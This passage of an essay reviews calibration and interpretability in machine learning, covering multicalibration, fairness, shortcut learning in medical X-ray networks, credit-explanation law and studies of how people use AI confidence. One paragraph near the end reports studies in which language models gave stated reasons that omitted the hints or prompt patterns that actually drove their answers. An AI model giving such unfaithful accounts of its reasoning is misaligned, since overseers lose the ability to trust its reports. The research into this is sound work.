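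More favourable evidence comes from Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require the user to list any groups. It trains decision trees on each case's features and the model's prediction, so the trees can find regions where the predictions are off. It repeats this with the corrected predictions until the loss on held-out data stops falling. On 11 public datasets, the method reduced the multicalibration error of a logistic regression by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. In live tests at Meta, it did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. On another 120 models, it lowered the ECE of 86%.

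These are the company's own figures, and part of the improvement isn't due to calibration. Precision-recall AUC, which measures discrimination, also improved on 24 of the 27 models. Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the predictions, so Tax and colleagues must have achieved this by extracting more information from the features, much as further training would. Logistic regression is also a weaker starting point than the neural networks that Hansen and colleagues found hard to improve, so the two studies are compatible. Multicalibration seems most useful when there is a lot of data and the original model has missed patterns in it.

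### Calibration and equal error rates

A predictor that is calibrated in every group can still make different kinds of error in different groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with forecasts for ten days in two cities. In city A, the forecast is an 80% chance of rain every day, and it rains on eight days. In city B, the forecast is 20% every day, and it rains on two. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But on the sunny days, the forecast was 80% in city A and 20% in city B, so the mayor of city A might complain that the forecasts unfairly put off tourists.

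Fairness researchers call a predictor balanced if people with the same outcome receive the same average prediction in every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg, Chouldechova, Pleiss and others showing that calibration and balance are incompatible except in special cases. The reason is simple. Let b be the frequency of a disease in a group, s_1 the average predicted risk of members who have it, and s_0 that of members who don't. If the predictions are calibrated, their overall average equals b:

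b = b × s_1 + (1 − b) × s_0

which can be rearranged to

b / (1 − b) = s_0 / (1 − s_1)

If two groups have the same s_0 and s_1, the right side is the same for both, so the disease must be equally common in both. The only exception is perfect prediction, where s_0 is 0 and s_1 is 1. For example, average predictions of 0.8 for the sick and 0.2 for the healthy are consistent with calibration in a group where half the people are sick. In a group where 20% are sick, the same averages give an overall mean prediction of 0.32, which overstates the risk by 12 percentage points.

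The two averages are closely related to error rates. A higher s_0 means healthy people receive higher predicted risks, so with a single threshold they usually get more false alarms. A developer can adjust a predictor to equalise the error rates between groups, but this generally makes the predictions less calibrated if the disease is more common in one group.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prefer to strengthen calibration because it is compatible with accurate prediction, while balance sometimes is not. Their two-cities example supports this preference when the outcomes are recorded correctly and nobody could have predicted which days would be sunny. They explicitly do not address bias in the data. If a court uses arrests to measure reoffending, and the police arrest people more readily in one neighbourhood, a predictor can be perfectly calibrated for arrests in both neighbourhoods and still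 overstate how often people in the heavily policed one reoffend.

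## Why a probability is not an explanation

When a calibrated classifier diagnoses pneumonia with a confidence of 0.8, a doctor knows that about 80% of diagnoses made with that confidence are right, but not whether this one came from a shadow in the left lung, the shape of the ribs or a letter a technician placed on the film. An explanation would identify what in the scan and the network produced the diagnosis and what would have changed it. It might show that the network would have answered "healthy" without the shadow.

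A doctor can have a reliable probability without an explanation of the decision, or a complete explanation of a decision whose probability is wrong. The rule "report a 99% chance of pneumonia if the patient's temperature is above 38°C" is easy to understand, but its probability is far too high if only half of these patients have pneumonia.

### Confidence as a form of transparency

Guo and colleagues remark that calibrated confidence matters for interpretability, and in support they cite a 1996 paper by the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby on people's intuition for probabilities. Cosmides and Tooby found that people reason much better about frequencies, such as 8 out of 10 patients, than about the probability of a single event. This finding supports the narrower claim that a doctor may understand a confidence of 0.8 if she can picture it as 80 out of 100 similar cases.

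In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) observe that research on transparency has mostly dealt with explanations, meaning reasons for a model's behaviour. They propose reporting uncertainty as a second form of transparency, because someone who knows these reasons may still be unable to judge whether the model is wrong or lacks the knowledge to handle a case. In their main example, a model estimates whether a patient has breast cancer. If the training data include few young patients, the model may make more mistakes on them, and high uncertainty would warn the doctor. Bhatt and colleagues say the uncertainty estimates must first be calibrated, because estimates that don't match the true frequencies give people false information.

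Uncertainty can come from noise, such as an unreliable test, or from a lack of data about similar cases. An ensemble can help distinguish the two. If all five of its networks give a woman a 0.6 chance of having breast cancer, the recorded facts probably aren't enough to determine whether she has it, and a better test might help. If they give 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20, the average is also 0.6, but the disagreement suggests that the training data contained too few women like her. Bhatt and colleagues also describe CLUE, a method that identifies which features of an input are responsible for the uncertainty. CLUE partly explains the model's uncertainty, but not its answer, and a developer has to run it as a separate analysis.

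Bhatt and colleagues' argument is convincing, because users should know how often a system is wrong, and where. But they call uncertainty complementary to explanation, and their argument does not show that it can replace explanation.

### The cases behind the number

Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability*, doubt that calibration helps a user understand a prediction, even in the way Guo and colleagues had in mind. A calibrated 0.7 describes the whole group of people to whom the model gives 0.7, and with a complex model the user doesn't know who is in that group. It might include both a young smoker with a cough and an 80-year-old with a broken rib. Torabian and Urner conclude that the promise of calibration is meaningless in that case.

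A hospital can use calibrated confidences to set a referral threshold and estimate its costs without knowing what the patients at each confidence level have in common. Not knowing this is a bigger problem for a doctor who wants to understand one diagnosis.

Even a calibrated model with the highest possible accuracy can give the same probability to patients with different risks. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient, with a 10%, 30% and 90% chance of having a disease. A model that gives the first two types 0.2 and the third 0.9 is perfectly calibrated. If it diagnoses the disease whenever the probability is above 0.5, it is also as accurate as any model can be. Yet some of the patients given 0.2 have three times the risk of others. Torabian and Urner prove that such models exist except where the true probabilities take very few values.

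Calibration doesn't guarantee that a patient at 0.89 is more likely to be ill than one at 0.57. A user who ignores the exact figures and compares only their order still needs the model to rank every pair of patients by their true probabilities. A calibrated model that does this, and gives equal figures only to patients with equal risks, must give the true probability for each set of recorded features.

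Torabian and Urner suggest using a small decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions. Each final group has a readable description, such as "over 65, with a fever and no cough", and the user can limit the number of groups. A doctor then knows which patients a probability of 0.7 refers to. She still doesn't know why 70% of them are ill, but she can compare the description with what she knows about the disease.

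In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that if people have seen the usual measures of a model's performance and still ask for an interpretation, they must want something those measures don't capture. The usual measures need only predictions and correct labels. Calibration error also needs only these, so a low value can't by itself meet the demand for an interpretation.

Lipton distinguishes transparency, or understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which give useful information about a decision without revealing the mechanism. A model may be transparent because a person can work through the whole calculation, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because we understand how the training algorithm behaves. A confidence of 0.8 provides none of these kinds of understanding. Lipton also describes a student who asks her adviser where to submit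 a paper and hears only the name of a conference. She can't combine this answer with her own knowledge. If the adviser added that he was 80% sure, she would know how far to rely on him, but not whether he had noticed that her paper was too long for that conference.

He also warns that "interpretability" has no agreed definition and that simple models are not automatically interpretable. In a linear model, for example, the weight for flu vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. If interpretability were defined broadly enough to include reliable confidence, Guo and colleagues would be right by definition, but the doctor would still not know what produced the diagnosis.

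### Two networks with identical probabilities

Suppose a developer has thousands of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One network tells the animals apart by their shape and another by the colour of the ground. Both networks can give the same probability for every photograph, and then they will have the same accuracy, ECE, Brier score, AUC and any other measure calculated from the probabilities and labels. But if the developer replaces the grass behind a cow with sand, only the network that relies on the ground will change its answer to "camel".

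She could also collect photographs of cows on beaches, where the two networks would disagree, but she would have to suspect the background first. When she varies the background to see whether the answer changes, she is already looking for an explanation, and she learns nothing about cues she hasn't thought of.

Scorzato makes the general version of this argument in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*. However much data people collect, infinitely many models fit it equally well, and for any prediction, some of these models will make it. Statistical methods can handle errors with a known distribution, such as chance variation in a sample. Estimating other errors, such as those from unrepresentative data or a wrong model, requires further assumptions. Even a success rate on test cases predicts future success only if future cases resemble the test cases.

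According to Scorzato, scientists make such assumptions acceptable partly by keeping them few and stating them clearly. For a deep network, the assumptions include up to billions of weights and many details of the training process. Developers also rarely specify, in measurable terms, the range of inputs for which the network is valid. Scorzato concludes that a model must be interpretable before anyone can plausibly judge its reliability.

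This conclusion is stronger than the cow and camel example supports. Scorzato accepts that the same problem affects traditional science. Newton's laws are easy to state, yet physicists tested them for over two centuries before discovering that they don't always hold. He also says that we can't dismiss deep networks for their complexity, since often no simpler model does the same job. His argument shows that every claim of reliability depends on assumptions that data can't fully justify. But understanding the model isn't the only way to support those assumptions, because tests under deliberately varied conditions can also help.

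Temperature scaling can calibrate a network without changing how it reaches a decision, so calibration alone does not explain the decision. Suppose it lowers an X-ray network's confidence in a diagnosis from 0.95 to 0.80, which matches the observed accuracy. The network still processes the scan as before and gives the same diagnosis, so someone who couldn't explain the diagnosis before the correction still can't. Some other methods improve calibration during training and do change the computation, but calibration doesn't require that change.

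### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US healthcare project from the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a less accurate method that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

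The rule reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than the average pneumonia patient.

Calibration doesn't reveal the danger. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients died with intensive care and 25% would have died at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records, and it would also be calibrated on new records from the same hospital. But if doctors start sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, a quarter of the asthmatic patients will die. The 5% is correct for patients who receive the usual care, but the decision changes that care. In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said that the original model was correct for actuarial use, such as by a health insurer,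 but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment that lowered their risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

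Caruana and colleagues infer from the simpler models that the networks had also learned the pattern. This is very likely, but they don't report a direct test. The readable rule was also only part of the solution. "Asthma lowers the risk" accurately describes how the model treats asthma, but someone with medical knowledge had to find it implausible and trace it to intensive care.

The 2015 paper also tested whether a readable model has to be less accurate, using data on 14,199 patients with 46 features each. The model adds up a curve for each feature and ten terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can see how much each one contributes to the risk. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The comparison didn't include a neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable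 model lost little or no accuracy.

The curves showed the asthma pattern again, along with others that no one had noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. If an investigation confirms this, doctors can remove or redraw those curves without retraining the model.

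### Networks that recognised the hospital

Image networks have no named features to inspect, so any shortcuts they take are harder to find. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

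If we ignored the X-ray and used the pneumonia rate at each patient's hospital as that patient's predicted probability, the predictions would be calibrated as long as the rates stayed the same. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients this way gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The predictions would therefore be both calibrated and good at separating sick patients from healthy ones, even though they use no information about any individual patient's lungs.

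Networks can easily learn to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one that correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of X-rays from each of two hospitals, Mount Sinai and the NIH. Their pneumonia network, trained on X-rays from both, had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the combined set, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on those from the NIH alone and 0.815 on those from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Much of its apparent skill therefore seems to have come from telling the hospitals apart.

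They tested this by choosing training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the original hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, it did better at the original hospitals but not in Indiana.

Checking calibration at a new hospital would have revealed a problem. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 on a reliability diagram, but the slopes across the hospitals ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. However, a bad slope doesn't identify the cause, and the check may not reveal a shortcut that also works at the new hospital.

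DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found such shortcuts in networks that detect COVID-19. Following published designs, they trained networks on 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and more than 112,000 X-rays without the disease from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

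DeGrave and colleagues then tested which changes to an X-ray would change the networks' predictions. They took one X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it, and swapped the markers that show the left or right side of the body. The marker that was more common on COVID-19 X-rays raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the X-ray also raised the odds. These experiments explain the predictions in a way that no calibration test could, because they identify features that changed the predictions but had nothing to do with the disease.

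The networks may also have learned some real signs of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues trained another type of network to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 cases. It made the lungs more opaque, as a radiologist would expect, and also altered the markers and borders. But some of the irrelevant cues, including the patient's position, appeared in both sets of data. A network that relies on such a cue can stay accurate at a new hospital, and its confidence may stay calibrated too. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that testing on data from other hospitals may not be enough to reveal this reliance.

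Removing known cues may not be enough either. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks could still use differences between data sources to separate COVID-19 from pneumonia after the researchers cropped the X-rays to the lungs and dealt with large age differences. One suggested reason is that hospitals used a dedicated machine for COVID-19 patients, which left a recognisable signature on the images. All of these were research networks trained on public or pooled data, so the results don't show how common shortcuts are in medical products.

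### Whether tested reliability is enough

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told *Wired* in 2018 that people can't explain how they do most of the things they do, and that asking them to explain a decision forces them to make up a story. He thought regulators should judge neural networks by how well they perform. The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. When our knowledge of causes is incomplete, London argues, explaining how a system produces its results can matter less than checking that they are accurate.

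Lipton agrees that the human brain has none of the forms of transparency he describes, but adds that human decisions may still have useful post-hoc explanations. A doctor can't describe what her neurons did, but a colleague can ask whether she would have made the same decision if the patient had not had asthma, and can compare her answer with her other decisions. Hinton is right that her answer may be a made-up story, which is a good reason to test explanations from people and software, but not to do without them.

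The comparison with aspirin supports a stricter test than calibration. Doctors trust such drugs largely because trials measured their effect by giving them to some patients and not others. A calibration check on past records only measures what happened under earlier decisions. The pneumonia model would have passed such a check. A trial in which doctors acted on its predictions could have exposed the danger, but patients might have died. The researchers had planned a clinical trial, and they considered it too risky to include networks they couldn't understand. So explanations are useful even to someone who accepts London's view, because they help researchers decide whether a trial is safe to start.

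In some settings, tested performance is enough. Scorzato gives the example of networks that search for new drugs or materials. Scientists verify each candidate independently, so the reliability of the result depends on that check and not on the network. Lipton similarly writes that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability serves no purpose. But a person denied a loan may want to know what counted against her, no matter how accurate the lender's model is.

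### Legal duties to give reasons

Some of the clearest legal rules on this question concern credit scores, which often represent the probability that someone will repay a debt. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates such probabilities for lenders. In a December 2023 case about the agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the probability is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender draws strongly on it. An agency therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by arguing that it only supplies a number and the lender decides.

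In February 2025, the same court ruled on what a company has to explain, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. DeGrave and colleagues obtained a similar kind of explanation by altering X-rays. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the competing interests.

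In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires less than the European ruling does. A lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons, at least on request, and it isn't enough to tell the applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, but the official commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

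None of these duties depends on calibration. A lender that estimates a 62% chance of repayment owes the applicant the same reasons whether that estimate is perfectly calibrated or far off. Knowing the reasons for a score also doesn't mean knowing why someone will or won't repay. Lipton points out that people can improve their credit rating by repeatedly asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which has no effect on their ability to pay. These rules don't settle what a hospital owes a patient whose scan a network has read.

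### Explanations that use calibrated probabilities

Some explanation methods work better with calibrated probabilities, although calibration itself doesn't explain a network's decision. Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) showed in *Calibrate to Interpret* that interpretations of image classifiers are sensitive to calibration, and they recommend calibrating a network before interpreting it.

The connection is clearest for methods that change parts of an input and record how the output changes. To explain why a network classifies a photograph as a bee, such a method covers different regions, for example with black, and runs the network on each altered version. A region is important if covering it sharply lowers the probability of "bee". Two popular versions are Shapley values, which average the effect of revealing a region over all combinations of other visible regions, and LIME, which fits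 a simple linear model to the outputs for the altered photographs.

Such photographs look very different from the training data, so the probabilities can be badly wrong. Suppose the network gives "bee" a probability of 0.99 for the original photograph and 0.95 when the method covers the insect. The probability drops by only 0.04, so the bee seems to matter little. But if the network is right on only 60% of such altered photographs when it reports 0.95, a calibrated probability would have dropped by about 0.39.

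Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, make this precise for the importance of a set of features across all inputs. They define it as the reduction in average log loss when the network sees those features instead of an input with every feature altered. They prove that

measured importance = baseline bias + information − calibration error

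The baseline bias depends on what the network predicts when every feature is altered. The information term measures how much the network's output indicates about the correct class when only the chosen features are left unaltered, and the calibration error is measured on that same output. If the information is 0.50, the calibration error is 0.40 and the bias is zero, the measured importance of the features is only 0.10. If the network were perfectly calibrated under every alteration, the measured importance would equal the information.

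They also prove a bound for explanations of single predictions, but it is too loose to be useful. With probability 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual explanation and the one that a perfectly calibrated network would produce is at most

2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 × log(1/δ))

When the bound is set to hold with 95% probability, its last term alone is about 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared difference cannot exceed 4. The bound would therefore hold however poor the calibration was, and evidence that calibration improves individual explanations has to come from experiments.

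For these experiments, Decker and colleagues developed ReCalX, which uses a different temperature depending on how much of the input the explanation method has altered. In an earlier version of the paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, they fitted ten temperatures for each of three image networks, using 200 photographs with ten altered versions per level. The largest calibration error fell by 85% to 96%. The explanations also agreed more closely with human judgments of which parts of an image matter, for all three networks and for both Shapley values and LIME.

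This agreement is only indirect evidence that the explanations are correct. If a network relies on a marker at the edge of an X-ray, an accurate explanation should highlight the marker, even though no radiologist would. The later paper also reports that ReCalX makes explanations more robust and better at identifying features that matter for the network's performance, which is more relevant evidence.

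Changing the temperature can change an explanation even though it leaves the network's computation alone, because these methods explain the reported probability, which depends on both the network and the correction. If the Shapley values were calculated for the logits instead, a single temperature would divide them all by the same number and leave their order unchanged. An explanation therefore has to specify which output it explains.

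Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations*, build calibration into the explanation from the start. Their method is for two-class problems and uses a correction called Venn-Abers. It fits isotonic regression twice, adding the new case to the held-out data once as a negative and once as a positive. This gives a lower probability p_0 and a higher one p_1, which it combines into

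p = p_1 / (1 − p_0 + p_1)

If p_0 is 0.70 and p_1 is 0.76, p is about 0.72. The method then changes one feature at a time and calculates new calibrated probabilities. The weight of a feature is p minus the average probability for its other values. If a patient's risk would be 0.50 or 0.42 with other blood pressure readings, the average is 0.46 and the weight of blood pressure is 0.72 − 0.46 = 0.26. Each weight comes with an interval, and the method can also calculate the probability for a different feature value. This gives the user something close to the information the European court described.

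Löfström and colleagues assume that explaining a poorly calibrated model has questionable value because the model doesn't reflect reality. That assumption is reasonable for a doctor who wants to learn about a disease, but an applicant who wants to know why a lender refused her needs an explanation of the model the lender used, even if it was poorly calibrated. Their method fits its correction to real cases and then applies that correction to altered ones, so the problem that Decker and colleagues describe may affect it too. If a hospital applied the method to the pneumonia data, the resulting explanation would probably be that asthma lowers the risk. It would correctly explain the prediction and could help a doctor spot the problem, but it would be dangerous as a guide to treatment.

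### Reasons written by language models

A language model can give reasons for its answer, but those reasons need a separate test of faithfulness, meaning whether they name what influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, but their reasons almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it used one. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the rates may have changed. Checking a model's calibration can't replace such tests, because a model can be right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80%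 confidence and still give false reasons for all of them.

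## What people do with a confidence figure and with an explanation

Guo and colleagues cited work by Cosmides and Tooby to support their assumption that people read probabilities naturally, but that work didn't involve advice from a model. Other researchers have since given people AI advice with a confidence figure, an explanation or both, and measured whether they followed the advice at the right times.

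### Confidence compared with an explanation

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early comparison in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how many out of ten people who shared each fact earned more than that amount. The advice came from a real model trained on the census data, and the researchers had checked that its probabilities matched the outcomes.

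After 20 practice rounds, each worker made 40 predictions. For each one, the worker gave an answer first and then chose whether to keep it or use the model's. Half of the workers also saw the model's confidence, worded as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues also varied whether workers saw the model's answer before choosing, and whether the model lacked one fact that the workers had. This gave eight conditions with nine workers in each.

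Workers who saw the model's confidence used its answer more often when the confidence was above 80%. Workers who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. This difference remained even when workers had to choose whether to use the model's answer without seeing the answer. So people can use a calibrated probability to decide when to rely on a model, at least when the probability is worded as a frequency.

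However, seeing the model's confidence did not make the workers' final answers more accurate. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. Suppose the model is right 55% of the time on its least certain cases and a worker 50%. The model's low confidence is justified, but a worker who uses her own answer instead does even worse. When the model was most confident, the workers seldom disagreed with it anyway. Confidence can improve joint decisions only if people know something that helps where the model is weak.

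In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence with a chart of Shapley values, which showed how far each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. They thought people might trust a prediction less if no fact stood out. The chart had no detectable effect on people's accuracy, or on how often they relied on the model at any level of confidence. This experiment had only nine new participants, whom the researchers compared with nine from each of two earlier conditions. These groups were big enough to detect the large effect of showing confidence, but too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

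### Explanations added to confidence

Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and had about 100 in each condition after exclusions. The workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The advice came from real neural networks. Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the networks were about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

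On the beer reviews, workers alone were right 82% of the time and the network alone 84%. Workers who saw the network's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Other workers also saw highlights on the words that, according to LIME, had most influenced the network's answer. They were right 88% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

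On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the network's answer made people more accurate when the network was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, the explanation helped people even when the network was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the network's mistakes on these reviews were obvious enough that people learned to ignore its advice.

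The researchers also tested explanations written by people. For the reviews, one of them picked out a short, convincing phrase for each answer. For the law questions, they shortened the explanations in a study guide and wrote arguments for the wrong options. Accuracy still didn't improve significantly over confidence alone. These texts give reasons for an answer without showing what the network relied on, so they don't explain its decision. They do show that a persuasive argument can lead people to agree with a wrong answer. Only the LIME highlights were an attempt to show what influenced the network.

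Two 2026 studies have similar results but are harder to interpret. In *The explanation makes sense*, people classified news with the help of a language model that gave a label and an explanation. When the model's label was right, the share of people who agreed with the reference label rose from 68% to 76%. When it was wrong, the share fell from 26% to 18%. People saw the label and the explanation together, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two changed their answers.

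In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. The explanation raised their average confidence in their own answers from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make those answers more accurate. The reported test statistics imply that only about 27 people took part. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), whose statistics imply about 300 participants, found no evidence that explanations increased people's confidence more than the advice alone did. It is therefore uncertain whether explanations generally make people overconfident.

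### Confidence that is deliberately too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities in photographs, with three options for each. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people, but the researchers set its average confidence at 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 11 people with the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too high, and 12 with the underconfident AI noticed that it was too low. Most thought the confidence was appropriate.

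People adopted the advice 70% of the time when it was overconfident, 57% when it was calibrated and 40% when it was underconfident. The calibrated advice improved their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident advice and 6.5 for the underconfident advice.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their answers. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognised the problem. But they also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected good advice, so the warning did not significantly improve the results. A developer who knows that a model is overconfident should correct its confidence instead of just warning users.

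Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that overconfident advice can help people answer more accurately. They gave lay participants advice on paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and incomes. The advice was presented as an AI's but was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. To exaggerate its confidence, the researchers applied the formula for Platt scaling to the logit of the recommended answer. They chose a and b to make people's final answers as good as possible, as predicted by a trained model of how people respond to advice, rather than to match observed frequencies. With a = 1 and b = 1, for example, a confidence of 50% would appear as 73%. Each task had 50 participants, half of whom, on average, saw the exaggerated version. It improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks.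 When the researchers repeated two of the tasks with British participants, accuracy was higher with the exaggerated advice, by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

In both studies, people followed advice more often when it looked more confident. Whether this helps depends on how much good advice they would otherwise ignore. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people working alone were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more would help. An AI that is wrong on 30% of photographs leads people into more mistakes when its stated confidence is too high. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users, and they don't recommend it for practical use. They gave participants no feedback, so nobody could learn that the confidence was too high.

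In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn how an AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. They asked 200 lay participants to judge whether a simulated AI was right about which colour had the most dots in a brief animation. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could learn only from the AI's confidence and the feedback after each of the 50 rounds. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, and it rose to about the same level when the AI was underconfident or unbiased.

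Li and Steyvers describe this learning as a mental version of Platt scaling, in which people adjust its two numbers a little after each round, depending on how wrong they were. Participants began by believing that an AI reporting 50% confidence is right about 65% of the time. Learning was much harder when the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of people in that condition failed to learn the pattern.

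This experiment made learning unusually easy. The confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have been 97% accurate. Feedback was also immediate, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or may never find out.

### When a calibrated probability conflicts with the doctor's own view

Even perfect calibration may not be enough if a person combines the model's confidence with her own. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove this for people who follow a rule that seems rational. If they would act at some level of confidence, they would also act if they, the model or both were more confident.

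Suppose a classifier gives 100 patients a 0.4 chance of having a disease and another 100 a 0.6 chance. A doctor has her own view of each patient:

| Classifier's probability | Doctor's view | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Unsure | 80 | 22 (27.5%) |
| 0.4 | Fairly sure of disease | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| 0.6 | Unsure | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| 0.6 | Fairly sure of disease | 50 | 30 (60%) |

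The classifier is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's view is informative too, since patients are more likely to be ill when she is fairly sure. The pattern could arise if, when the classifier gives 0.6, she is sure because of the same shadow on the scan that the classifier used, so her view adds no information. When it gives 0.4, she may be sure because of a blood test that the classifier doesn't have.

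If treating a sick patient has a benefit of 3 and treating a healthy one has a harm of 7, treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 70%. The best policy is to treat only the 20 patients in the second row, for a total benefit of 18 × 3 − 2 × 7 = 40. But a doctor who follows the rule and treats those patients must also treat the 50 in the last row, which adds 30 × 3 − 20 × 7 = −50. Her best option under the rule is to treat nobody, for a total of zero.

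Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that this can happen even if the classifier gives the exact probability of disease for the data it receives. The doctor needs a property they call alignment, which means that the chance of the event never falls when one confidence rises and the other stays the same or rises too. The table's figures are not aligned, because the chance falls from 90% to 60% when the classifier's probability rises and the doctor stays fairly sure. If the two confidences are perfectly aligned, some policy that follows the rule is the best possible one.

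Multicalibration is one way to achieve alignment. The developer calibrates the classifier separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, so the 20 patients in the second row get 0.9 and the 50 in the last row get 0.6. This requires the doctor to enter her own confidence before she sees the classifier's. The corrected probability then takes hers into account, so she can compare it directly with 0.7.

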